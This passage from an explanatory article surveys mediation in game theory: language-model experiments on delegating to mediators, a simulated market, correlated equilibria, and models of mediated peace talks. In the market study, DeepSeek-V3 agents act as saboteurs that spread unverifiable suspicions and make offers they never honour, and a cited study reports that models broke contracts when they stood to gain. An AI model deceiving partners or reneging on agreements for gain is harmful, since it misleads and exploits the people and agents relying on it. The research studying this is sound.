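The public goods game is probably harder for mediation because it has three players, and one unreliable player is enough to ruin the strict plan. Only GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. Both are absent from 44% of possible pairs but only 30% of possible trios. Contracts also needed everyone's consent, but the models signed them more consistently than they delegated.

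The scores of individual models fit this explanation. Under mediation, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87, GPT-5.2 scored 0.76, Qwen3-30B scored 0.58 and GPT-4o scored 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant choice but still picked its action partly at random to "stay unpredictable". This made it miss out on cooperation or exposed it to exploitation, with none of the benefit that randomness has in a game like rock-paper-scissors.

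Claude averaged 2.08 points in the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator, slightly more than the 2 each player gets from full cooperation. Some of its partners must therefore have cooperated while Claude, or the mediator on its behalf, defected. A good plan has the mediator defect against a player who cooperates without delegating, so careless players lose points to careful ones.

This penalty explains the last column of the table. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that began with equal numbers of each model, then repeatedly increased the share of the models that scored best. This imitates users who switch to whichever model earns them more. With a mediator, the population ended in full cooperation, and GPT-4o would have scored only 0.25 against the models that remained. Without any mechanism, cooperation fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the models that cooperated lost points. No model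 learned during the simulation, so the perfect score came from removing weaker models rather than improving them.

### Designing and choosing the mediator

The models also had to design a mediator worth using. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89% of the proposed plans made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o often proposed bad plans in both of these games, Qwen3-30B did so in the traveler's dilemma, and GPT-5.2 did so in the public goods game.

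A plan that cooperates whether one or both players delegate can look generous, but it leaves a player who delegates alone unprotected. One of the paper's sample prompts shows a winning plan that plays the same action in both cases. The vote was supposed to filter out bad plans, and the group often needed only one good proposal. In most settings, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90% of the time, but mediation in the public goods game was an exception.

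Even a perfect plan can't always make delegation the safe choice. In the traveler's dilemma, the best price to name depends on the other player's price. If only one player delegates, a mediator that sees only how many players delegated must use the same price, or the same random mix of prices, whatever the other player names. No such choice is best against every price, so players have to expect each other to delegate. The four better models did so, and each averaged more than 4.4 out of a possible 5.

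Mediation also helped in the stag hunt, a game where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium but a player who cooperates alone gets a low payoff. Mediation raised the average payoff from 3.67 to 4.71 out of 5, while contracts raised it to 4.33. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did especially badly with contracts in this game, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

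Most of the failures came from an old model and a small one, which suggests that newer models would delegate more reliably. It is less clear how well they would cope with players whose positions differ. A mediator that must treat all its clients alike can't reach a compromise like the one in the sacrifice game. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which studied language models negotiating agreements in forms ranging from ordinary language to computer code, found that the models performed poorly in asymmetric settings.

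### A marketplace with saboteurs

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) tested mediation in a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of a good it needed, so two agents who swapped one unit each both gained 2 points. But an agent could also take the other's goods and deliver nothing.

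The agents first proposed and voted on a mediator design, which specified what would happen to a trade if both parties delegated it and if only one did. They then decided trade by trade whether to delegate. If both parties delegated, neither could cheat. The market ran for 200 rounds, during which Ng and Shen added three waves of agents that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders.

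Honest agents earned an average of 1,556 points with mediation and 1,209 when they could only talk. The agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades. Mediation beat all six other mechanisms, including public reputation scores, fines from an automated regulator, and the freedom to cut ties with cheats.

The 29% improvement is much smaller than the one Tewolde and colleagues found, probably because this market worked fairly well without a mediator. Agents traded repeatedly with the same neighbours and could see each partner's record. A mediator is more valuable among strangers and cheats than among partners who already have reason to behave. Mediation raised earnings by 13% in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, and by 44% in the last 50, when nearly half the traders were cheats.

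Contracts scored 1,130 points, less than talk alone, although they had come first in the simpler games. An agent had to propose a contract, wait for the other party to review and sign it, and then carry it out, whereas delegating a trade took a single step and was free. The agents completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 8,330 under mediation. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of 6 points.

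Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with saboteurs, also run by DeepSeek-V3, and refined the saboteurs' instructions over six versions. The most effective version spread unverifiable suspicions about honest traders' motives and made attractive offers that it never honoured. Honest agents earned 13.3% less than they had with the simple cheats, but trade did not collapse.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so these differences may be partly due to chance. For example, the first version of the saboteurs raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. Ng and Shen think these saboteurs accidentally gave the others more opportunities to trade, but a change of this size could also be ordinary variation between runs. The lead over talk alone is about twice as large and therefore more credible, but the experiment still needs to be repeated.

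The instructions also favoured mediation by describing delegation as the agents' "strongest tool against defection". The sample answer for the design stage was itself a sound plan that carried out a trade if both parties delegated and cancelled it if only one did. The experiment therefore supports the claim that mediation can protect a market more strongly than the claim that agents would discover its advantages for themselves.

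### Mediators that could not break their rule

In both studies of language models, the agents knew the mediator's rule in advance and the software always followed it. The saboteurs in the marketplace arrived after the vote and could not corrupt the mediator. The earlier learning agents had to discover from experience how their mediator behaved, but no party could bribe it or change its objective. These experiments therefore measure whether agents will delegate to a reliable mediator, not whether they can recognise an unreliable one.

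The models' reasoning in the study by Tewolde and colleagues reflects this. The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the reasons the models gave for their decisions. Under mediation, the models mostly wrote about their own payoffs and equilibria. They hardly ever considered whether they could trust anyone, and had little reason to, since the prompt stated exactly what the mediator would do. Similarly, some prompts in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which uses game theory to test models for safety risks, simply state that the other party has signed a legally binding agreement with independent verification.

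Language models are much less dependable when they have to carry out an agreement themselves. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (August 2026) let models negotiate contracts and then choose whether to honour them. The models broke the contracts when they stood to gain. Direct prohibitions in the prompt and incentives from repeated dealings made this less common, but often substantially reduced overall gains. The study did not include mediators, but a mediator that is itself a language model might abandon its plan for similar reasons. This could not happen in the delegation experiments, because the mediator was a few lines of code.

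## Mediators that only recommend actions

The mediators in those experiments all had the right to act for their clients, but many agents can't or won't grant that right. A government, for example, doesn't give a diplomat command of its army. A mediator can still privately recommend an action to each agent. The theory of such recommendations goes back to 1974, when the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium.

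### Recommendations in the game of chicken

Take the game of chicken again, this time with payoffs that make a crash less of a disaster.

| | Second driver yields | Second driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First driver dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and gets 7 while the other yields and gets 2. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, yielding averages 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67 and daring averages 7 × 2/3 = 4.67, so neither driver gains by changing. In this equilibrium, both drivers dare and crash one time in nine.

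Suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both drivers yield, only the first yields, or only the second yields. It tells each driver whether to yield, but not what it told the other.

- A driver told to dare can infer that the other was told to yield. Obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6.
- A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare. Obeying averages (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and disobeying averages (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

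Both drivers therefore obey, and each averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5. They do better than in the random equilibrium because the mediator coordinates their choices so that they never both dare.

The mediator can do slightly better still. Suppose it tells both drivers to yield with probability p, and otherwise picks one at random to yield and tells the other to dare. A driver told to yield will obey if 6p + 2(1 − p)/2 is at least 7p, so p can be at most 1/2. At that limit each driver averages 5.25, and no other correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher total. If the mediator always told both to yield, each would get 6 by obeying, but either could get 7 by daring while the other yielded.

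In general, let z(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be the probability that the mediator recommends action aᵢ to agent i and the combination a₋ᵢ to the others. The rule is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative a′ᵢ,

Σ z(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the others might be told. Each agent must do at least as well by obeying as by switching, given what its own recommendation reveals about the rest.

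A mediator can satisfy the condition without being fair, and an agent can have good reason to obey one that consistently favours its rival. For example, a mediator that always tells the first driver to dare and the second to yield also satisfies the condition, because the second driver gets 2 by obeying and 0 by daring.

### Why recommendations can't rescue the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so a mediator that only recommends actions can't get them to cooperate. The only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each, whereas a mediator that acts for both players can get them 2 each.

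A mediator that only recommends actions cannot punish a player who disobeys, because the other player has already received a recommendation and carries it out regardless. If players can instead delegate their actions to the mediator and one declines, the mediator can defect on behalf of the other.

Letting the mediator act for the drivers also helps in chicken. If only one driver delegates, the mediator dares on that driver's behalf, which leaves the other with at most 2. Both therefore delegate and get 6 each, compared with 5.25 under the best recommendations.

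### Agents with private information

So far the mediator has known everything that matters. If the agents have private information, it has to ask them for it, and they may lie. Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges extended Aumann's idea to this case in the 1980s. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) describes how a communication equilibrium works. The mediator first commits to a rule. Each agent then privately reports its type, meaning its private information. The mediator draws recommendations based on the reports and sends them privately, and the agents choose their actions.

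Write Uᵢ(t; r, d) for the average payoff of agent i when its true type is t, it reports r, and it responds to recommendations according to some plan d, while all the others are honest and obedient. The rule is a communication equilibrium if

Uᵢ(t; t, obey) ≥ Uᵢ(t; r, d) for every agent i, true type t, report r and plan d.

This condition includes two simpler constraints. Setting d to "obey" gives the honesty constraint that an agent that will follow its recommendation must not gain by lying. Setting r = t gives the obedience constraint that an agent that has told the truth must not gain by disobeying. Checking the two separately isn't enough, because an agent could still gain by lying first and then disobeying.

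For example, suppose a firm knows whether demand for its product is strong or weak. The mediator recommends a high price to the firm and its rival if the firm reports strong demand, and a low price to both if it reports weak demand. When demand is actually weak, the firm's profits are as follows.

| | Obeys the recommendation | Disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports weak demand** | 2 (both prices low) | 0 (only its own price high) |
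| **Reports strong demand** | 1 (both prices high) | 3 (only the rival's price high) |

The firm loses if it only lies to the mediator or only disobeys its recommendation. But it gains if it does both, by reporting strong demand, which leads the rival to raise its price, and then undercutting the rival.

A real mediator could use more elaborate procedures, with many rounds of questions and coded answers. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to study them all, because any outcome the agents can reach in an equilibrium of such a procedure is also the outcome of a communication equilibrium in which they simply report truthfully and follow the recommendations. According to *Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria* (2023), Myerson and Forges proved this for communication equilibria in 1986, and von Stengel and Forges proved a version for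 step-by-step recommendations in 2008.

*Hidden-Role Games* (2023) follows the usual proof. The new mediator simulates a copy of each agent, which plays the strategy that the agent used in the old procedure. It gives each copy the real agent's report, passes messages between the copies, and tells each real agent what action its copy chose. Suppose a seller who would accept $40 told the old mediator that she needed $50. She can now report $40, because her copy will ask for $50. Lying to the new mediator would only make her copy act in a way that she could have acted in the old procedure, where she had no reason to do so.

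The protocol must also specify what the mediator does when an agent reports nothing. In *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023), the mediator treats silence as a default report.

The principle doesn't imply that a mediator can always get useful information. Dai and Merotto study firms that compete on price, in a model where the firms are alike except for independent private information. If that information is each firm's own production cost, no mediator can do better than staying silent. Low-cost firms earn more on each sale, so they gain most when rivals raise their prices. To keep reports honest, a mediator would have to arrange higher rival prices for firms that report low costs. Getting firms to follow its recommendations would require the opposite, because firms want to raise their prices when they expect others to do the same, and high-cost firms charge more.

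If firms have private information about the strength of demand, a mediator can sometimes help by using information as a reward. When every firm reports demand below a cutoff, the mediator sometimes tells them so. A firm that reports low demand faces lower prices from its rivals on average than if it had reported high demand, but only a low report can give it extra information about what they will do. Dai and Merotto prove that useful communication is possible in this setting only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average.

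In the model, a communication equilibrium never leaves any type of firm worse off than it would be without communication. The firms' customers may be worse off, however. One case that motivated the work is RealPage, whose software used nonpublic data from competing landlords to recommend rents. Whenever sharing information could raise the firms' total profit, the best honest arrangement yields strictly less of it than a mediator that already knew everything could, because the information has to be elicited.

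### What the mediator needs

A mediator that only recommends actions has to know the payoffs well enough to check that each agent does best by obeying if the others obey. It also has to draw its recommendations at random according to the rule it announced, and keep each agent's recommendation from the others. In the game of chicken, a driver who learns that both were told to yield will dare instead, so leaking one driver's recommendation to the other is enough to make the arrangement fail.

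The mediator must also stick to its draw. Suppose it wants the highest total payoff, and it draws an outcome in which only one driver yields. The total would be 9, compared with 12 if both yielded, so it would have a reason to draw again. If the drivers expect this, a driver who is told to yield will infer that the other will probably yield too, and will dare.

Some of these requirements can be relaxed. Lehrer (1996) showed that a mediator can produce any correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities without making a random draw or sending private messages. Each agent sends the mediator an input, and the mediator announces to everyone a result determined by those inputs. Each agent can interpret the result differently because it knows its own input. The agents must still send their inputs privately.

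Knowledge of the payoffs is harder to do without. In chicken, suppose the mediator believes that daring against a yielding driver is worth 7, but it is really worth 7.2. Under the rule that averages 5.25, which leaves no margin for error, a driver told to yield faces a yielding opponent two times out of three. Obeying gives 4.67 and daring gives 4.8, so the driver disobeys. If both drivers do this, they crash every time. The rule with three equally likely outcomes has a lower average but is safer. A driver told to yield gets 4 by obeying and 3.6 by daring, and would keep obeying unless the payoff from daring against a yielding driver rose above 8.

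Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, turn this margin into a design choice. They assume that the mediator's errors about agent i's gain from disobeying follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σᵢ. The mediator then picks a confidence level and accepts a recommendation only if

(estimated benefit of obeying) ≥ k × σᵢ,

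where k is about 1.64 for 95% confidence and 2.33 for 99%. The safer rule in chicken has a margin of 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so it would pass at 95% confidence if σᵢ were no more than about 0.3.

A test of the method simulated three queues of aircraft competing for two landing sites, with a coordinator trying to reduce the total delay. At intermediate confidence levels, the delay cost after the agents had responded was 30–35% lower than with recommendations that ignored the uncertainty. Very high confidence levels eventually raised the delay cost again, because the coordinator had to reject too many useful recommendations. The coordinator can also try to learn the payoffs better. Im and colleagues found that it should start where uncertainty is large, the recommendation is common and the constraint limits the result, rather than simply where uncertainty is greatest.

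### Finding good rules in large games

In a small game, a computer can quickly find the best correlated equilibrium by linear programming, because the obedience conditions are linear in the probabilities that the mediator chooses. Finding an ordinary equilibrium, in which the agents choose independently, is much harder, and nobody knows an efficient method even for two players.

This advantage shrinks when agents make many decisions. An agent facing 30 yes-or-no decisions has about a billion possible plans, and a mediator can't list them all. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a broad class of large games, even an approximate correlated equilibrium is as hard to compute as an ordinary equilibrium, at least if the mediator's rule must fit in a list of manageable length.

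*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) shows that in games played in several steps, finding some correlated equilibrium is no harder than finding an ordinary equilibrium. But a mediator usually wants a good one, and the paper reports that determining whether any correlated equilibrium exceeds a given total payoff takes exponential time in the worst case.

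These last results concern mediators that reveal each agent's whole plan at the start, which also makes obedience harder to secure. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The first player can either stop and take 1.25 or go on to a second stage, where both players must pick the same concert. One concert gives the first player 2 and the other gives 1. If the mediator chooses the concert by coin toss and reveals it only at the second stage, the first player expects 1.5 from going on and does so. But if the mediator reveals the result at the start, the first player stops whenever the toss favours the worse concert. The paper's remedy is to use rules under which an agent expects the same payoff from obeying, whatever it is told, so learning its plan early gives it no reason to disobey. The resulting algorithm is efficient for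 a fixed number of players, but its running time rises steeply as players are added.

The simpler solution is to reveal each recommendation only when the agent needs it. *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (2026) designs such recommendations so that obeying is in the agents' interest at every step. Finding the best rule of this kind is still intractable in general if the mediator only sends messages to the agents, but it becomes tractable if the mediator also receives reports from them. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) gives an efficient algorithm for the best communication equilibrium, where the mediator remembers these reports and can pass information between agents. The paper shows that a mediator that only recommends actions behaves mathematically like one that forgets what it has learned,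 and that this forgetting makes the calculation hard. The problem is easiest when agents can stay silent but can't lie, for example because they must support their reports with documents.

### Steering agents that learn

Even a well-designed rule may fail because the agents have settled into a worse equilibrium. Suppose two agents get 1 each if both choose B, 0.5 each if both choose A, and nothing if they differ. If they are used to choosing A, neither gains by switching alone, but a mediator with money can get them to switch to B.

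In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023), the mediator promises each agent a small bonus for choosing its part of the target equilibrium, plus 1 if another agent does not choose its own part. With a bonus of 0.1, an agent that chooses B alone gets 1.1 instead of the 0.5 it would get from A. If both choose B, each gets 1.1 and would get 0 by switching to A. Choosing B is therefore always better, and once both agents do so, the mediator pays only the bonus. This extends the promise that kept two users on separate communication lines at no cost.

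The method works for any agents with no long-run regret, meaning that on average they do about as well as if they had always used the best single strategy. The longer the agents will play, the smaller the mediator can make the bonus, so the average payment per round approaches zero. But the mediator can't cap its total spending in advance. Once the money ran out, the agents could return to A for good and still have no regret, because A is the best reply to A.

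In games with a single step, the guaranteed limits on the average payment and on the distance from the target both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. In games with several steps, a mediator that sees only what happened can't observe what an agent would have done in situations that didn't arise, so no fixed limit on the payment per round is enough for every game, and the guarantees are weaker. To reach an equilibrium that involves randomness, including a correlated one, the mediator must give recommendations as well as payments.

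That method requires the mediator to know the agents' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how it can learn them. With a single agent, the mediator keeps adjusting its payments to make the agent's total reward as low as possible, while the agent tries to raise it. The payments end up cancelling the agent's preferences. If the agent values A at 0.3 more than B, the mediator ends up paying 0.3 more for B, which reveals the difference. Raising the payment until the agent switches would be unreliable, because a learning agent also reacts to past payments. The mediator learns only the differences in payoff between an agent's own actions, which is all it needs to check obedience.

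*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) combines all of this for games with several steps. The mediator initially knows the rules of the game and its own objective, but not the agents' payoffs, and it sees only the outcome of each round. It learns the payoffs, calculates the equilibrium that best serves its objective and steers the agents there. Over T rounds, the distance from the target shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4). The average payment shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to T^(−1/8), so halving the limit on it takes about 256 times as many rounds.

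The mediator's objective can be anything, so the equilibrium that best serves it may not be the one the agents would choose. The method also requires a lot of computation in large games because the learning stage tests every combination of the agents' complete plans. Two agents that each face ten yes-or-no decisions already have more than a million combinations.

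## What a mediator can learn from rivals

Those methods let a mediator learn the agents' payoffs by paying them and watching their choices over many rounds. But two governments on the brink of war won't play the same game thousands of times, so a mediator usually has to ask them what it needs to know. Each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight. Whether asking helps depends largely on what the governments are hiding.

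### A secret cost of war

*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) studies mediators who travel between rivals and carry information between them. In its main example, two countries dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. Country 1 demands a share, and country 2 accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole territory. Whoever wins, country 1 would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, and everyone knows this. Country 2's loss from fighting is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and only country 2 knows which. Its loss might be high because its voters wouldn't tolerate many casualties, for instance.

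Suppose country 1 would win with probability 0.4. War is then worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to country 1. It is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to country 2 if its cost is low, and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 if its cost is high. Country 1 has two sensible demands.

| Country 1 demands | If country 2's cost is low | If country 2's cost is high | Country 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | Country 2 accepts and keeps 0.5 | Country 2 accepts and keeps 0.5 | 0.5 |
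| **0.9** | Country 2 fights and averages 0.5 | Country 2 accepts and keeps 0.1 | 0.6 |

Country 1 does better on average with the larger demand, so it takes the risk, and war follows half the time. The war is wasteful because the two countries' payoffs from it add up to only 0.8. Both would have preferred to split the territory 0.4 to 0.6.

Country 2 could try to prevent the war by telling country 1 that its cost is low. But it would make the same claim if its cost were high, because country 1 would demand 0.5 instead of 0.9 if it believed the claim. Country 1 therefore learns nothing from the claim and still demands 0.9. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and are not binding.

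A mediator who relies on country 2's word has the same problem. If the mediator's message to country 1 depends on country 2's answer, country 2 will give whichever answer leads to the smaller demand when its cost is high. If the message doesn't depend on the answer, country 1 learns nothing from it.

Making the mediator's messages vague doesn't solve the problem either. If country 1 thinks there is a probability π that country 2's cost is low, the larger demand gives country 1 an average of 0.9 − 0.6π, so it prefers the smaller demand only if π is at least 2/3. For a message to raise π from 1/2 to 2/3, the mediator must send it more often when country 2 claims a low cost than when it admits a high one. But then country 2 would claim a low cost even when its cost is high.

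### Fey and Ramsay's theorem

Fey and Ramsay prove that the same is true of a broad class of crises. Any outcome that two countries can reach in equilibrium with a mediator's help is also an outcome they can reach by talking directly. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Each country's secret is its own cost of war. The same reasoning covers its resolve or how much it values the prize.
- The mediator knows only what the countries tell it and cannot check their claims.
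- The mediator cannot reward or punish the countries or change their options.
- Each country can reject any settlement and fight instead.

Within these limits, the mediator can have any goal, including victory for one side. It can meet the countries in public or in private and go back and forth between them any number of times.

To prove the theorem, Fey and Ramsay show how the countries can do the mediator's work themselves. By the revelation principle, we can describe any mediator as a rule that draws a pair of recommended actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the costs the countries report. To apply this rule without a mediator, the two countries simultaneously and publicly announce their costs, and each also announces a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two random numbers, drop anything before the decimal point (so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3), and use the result to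 make the draw. As long as one country picks its number at random, every result is equally likely whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw.

The countries then carry out the actions they have drawn. If either does something else, both reject the settlement and fight. Neither gains by provoking a war, because it values any settlement it would have accepted from the mediator at least as much as war.

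The theorem doesn't extend to every game. In chicken, for example, private recommendations raised the drivers' average payoff to 5.25, while open discussion could get them no more than 4.67. Private recommendations work there because each driver acts without knowing what the other will do, whereas the countries in Fey and Ramsay's crises can still reject a settlement after seeing what happened.

This conclusion contradicts a common view, which Fey and Ramsay attribute to Regan and Aydin among others, that a mediator helps because the parties tell it things they would never tell each other. They reply that a country has reason to lie to any mediator whose word would influence its rival. It can safely be frank with a mediator the rival ignores, but then its frankness achieves nothing. They apply the same argument to international organisations that collect states' reports about themselves.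 An organisation can still help by monitoring behaviour that other states can't see.

Fey and Ramsay also cite an experiment by Wilkenfeld and colleagues in which 212 students played out a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Some pairs had a mediator who could relay messages but couldn't see the parties' private payoffs. Their payoffs were no higher than those of pairs without a mediator, and may have been lower, which fits the theorem. But the mediated pairs also reached agreement more often, which the theorem does not explain. People may respond to a mediator's presence in ways unrelated to private information.

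### When the secret is who would win

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two parties dispute a prize worth 1. Each is strong with probability q and weak otherwise, and only that party knows which. War shrinks the prize to θ. Two parties of equal strength can each expect half of the reduced prize, while a strong party fighting a weak one can expect a share p of it.

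Suppose that q is 0.5 and that p and θ are both 0.8. The payoffs from war are then as follows.

| | Against a weak rival | Against a strong rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak party** | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| **Strong party** | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A strong party that knows nothing about its rival would reject the obvious proposal, an equal split of the prize, because it expects (0.64 + 0.40)/2 = 0.52 from war and would get 0.5 by settling. A weak party expects only 0.28 from war, so it would accept.

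The mediator in this model has no information, money or power of its own, and wants to make war as unlikely as possible. It first asks each party in private whether that party is strong or weak. It then either proposes a split, which each party can reject by going to war, or quits, in which case the parties fight. Both parties know the mediator's plan in advance. In cases like this one, a plan of the following form is optimal.

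| The parties report | The mediator's response |
|---|---|
| **Both weak** | Proposes an equal split |
| **One strong, one weak** | Proposes an equal split with probability m, and otherwise 0.64 for the strong party and 0.36 for the weak one |
| **Both strong** | Proposes an equal split with probability h, and otherwise quits |

Once a strong party realises that its rival is weak, it will accept no less than 0.64. Two conditions limit the choice of m and h.

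The first condition is that a strong party must accept an equal split when the mediator proposes one. The party can't tell from this proposal whether its rival is weak or strong. It knows only that the mediator makes the proposal with probability m if the rival is weak and h if the rival is strong. War would therefore give it an average of (0.64m + 0.40h)/(m + h). This is no more than 0.5 as long as

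m ≤ h/1.4.

The second condition is that a weak party must not gain by claiming to be strong. If it is honest, it gets 0.5 against a weak rival and an average of 0.36 + 0.14m against a strong one. If it claims to be strong, it gets an average of 0.64 − 0.14m against a weak rival. Against a strong rival, it gets 0.5 with probability h and otherwise has to fight a war worth 0.16 to it, which averages 0.16 + 0.34h. Both kinds of rival are equally likely, so honesty is at least as good if

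0.34h ≤ 0.06 + 0.28m.

War breaks out only when both parties are strong and the mediator quits, so the mediator wants h to be as large as possible. The second condition allows a larger h if m is larger, but the first limits m to at most h/1.4. Together they give h = 3/7 and m = 15/49. A strong party facing a weak one is offered 0.64 about 69% of the time and an equal split about 31% of the time. The mediator quits on two strong parties with probability 1 − h = 4/7. Both parties are strong a quarter of the time, so the probability of war is 1/7, or about 14%.

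The general formulas in the appendix of *Mediation and Peace* give the same result. They depend on two ratios. The first, λ = q/(1 − q), is the odds that a party is strong, which is 1 here. The second is

γ = (pθ − 1/2)/(1/2 − θ/2),

which compares what a strong party gains by fighting a weak rival instead of splitting equally with what it loses by fighting a strong one. Here it is 0.14/0.10 = 1.4. When λ is between γ/2 and γ, the highest possible probability of peace is

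(γ + 1)/((γ − λ + 1)(λ + 1)),

which is 6/7 in this case.

Weak parties get the whole gain from this peace. An honest weak party averages about 0.45 instead of 0.28, while an honest strong party averages 0.52, exactly what it would expect from war. A strong party is therefore indifferent between mediation and war.

Hörner and colleagues also compare the mediator with an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement. The best arbitrator would always give a strong party 0.597 against a weak one. A mediator can't do this openly, because a strong party that knew its rival was weak would fight for 0.64. But the mediator can offer the strong party 0.64 with 69% probability and 0.5 with 31% probability, which also averages 0.597. The mediator therefore achieves the same probability of peace as the arbitrator, without the power to enforce its proposals.

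### Why confidentiality helps

The same calculation shows what the parties could achieve without a confidential mediator. Hörner and colleagues model direct talks as a peace conference where both parties announce their strength simultaneously, after which a public lottery can determine whether the talks fail. A strong party that learns its rival is weak will not accept an equal split, so m must be 0. The second condition then limits h to 0.06/0.34, or 3/17. Two strong parties fight 82% of the time, and the overall probability of war is 7/34, or about 21%.

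If the parties exchange no information, the best proposal gives one of them 0.64 and the other 0.36. The party offered 0.36 fights whenever it is strong, so the probability of war is 50%. In this example, honest direct talks prevent more than half of the wars, and confidential mediation prevents almost a third of those that remain.

Confidentiality makes honesty more attractive to a weak party in two ways. An honest weak party sometimes gets half the prize from a strong rival that doesn't know it is weak. A weak party that pretends to be strong sometimes gets only half from a weak rival, instead of the 0.64 it hoped for. Because lying is less tempting, the mediator doesn't need to threaten war as often to prevent it.

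With these war payoffs, a mediator does better than direct talks only when the probability that a party is strong is between about 41% and 58%. If strength is less common, the best mediator never conceals a rival's weakness, so direct talks do just as well. If it is more common, even a strong party prefers an equal split to the risk of fighting another strong one, so nobody needs to reveal anything.

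If war is so destructive that γ is below 1, confidentiality helps whenever an equal split alone wouldn't secure peace. The danger in this case is that a strong party will pretend to be weak, infer its rival's strength from the proposal, and attack only if the rival is weak. To prevent this, the mediator sometimes proposes an unequal split to two weak parties, so that a party that claimed to be weak can't be sure from an unequal proposal whether its rival is strong.

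Hörner and colleagues proved that mediation outperforms direct talk, but their proof covers only simple forms of talk. Longer conversations could do better in principle, although they found no improvement when they simulated a second round of messages. They also note that some institutions rule out confidentiality. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, requires communications between the parties to be fully transparent.

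The choice of plan can also reveal a secret. Salamanca, in *Mediation Design by an Informed Party*, studies an expert who knows something that a decision-maker doesn't, and who chooses the plan a mediator will use to pass it on. If the expert picks the plan that best suits her information, her choice reveals part of it. The decision-maker may then do better by ignoring the mediator's recommendation. To avoid this, the expert would have to choose the same plan whatever she knew. This problem doesn't arise if the mediator or the decision-maker chooses the plan.

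### The commitment to quit

When two strong parties have told the truth, the mediator knows that both would accept an equal split, since it gives each 0.5, while war gives each 0.4. Yet the plan requires the mediator to withhold that proposal more than half the time. A mediator that wants peace has an incentive to propose the split anyway.

If the mediator always gave in to this temptation, a weak party could claim to be strong without risking war. It would average about 0.55 by lying and 0.45 by being honest, so weak parties would lie and the mediator could no longer tell who was strong.

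Hörner and colleagues prove that no adjustment to the proposals can solve this problem. If the parties tell the truth to a mediator that always does what is best for peace at that moment, it can always find a split that both will accept, so war never happens. Each party would then give whichever answer led to the larger average share, so they will be honest only if both answers lead to the same average share. By symmetry, this is at most half the prize, which a strong party won't accept because it expects 0.52 from war. A mediator that can't commit itself to quitting therefore can't get both parties to tell the truth and accept its proposals. The proof leaves open whether such a mediator could still help when the parties are only partly honest.

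An arbitrator without this commitment would do even worse. It would impose a peaceful settlement whatever the parties told it, so strong parties would refuse to take part.

It is unclear how often real mediators make such a commitment. Hörner and colleagues examined 134 attempts to settle disputes between states, of which 91 failed. After 38 of those failures, the mediator didn't try again with the same parties for at least ten years. In 116 of the 134 attempts, the mediator had quit at least once, which might mean that parties value mediators who are willing to leave. Hörner and colleagues don't regard this as conclusive, and a simpler explanation is that the busiest mediators account for many of the attempts and have had the most opportunities to quit.

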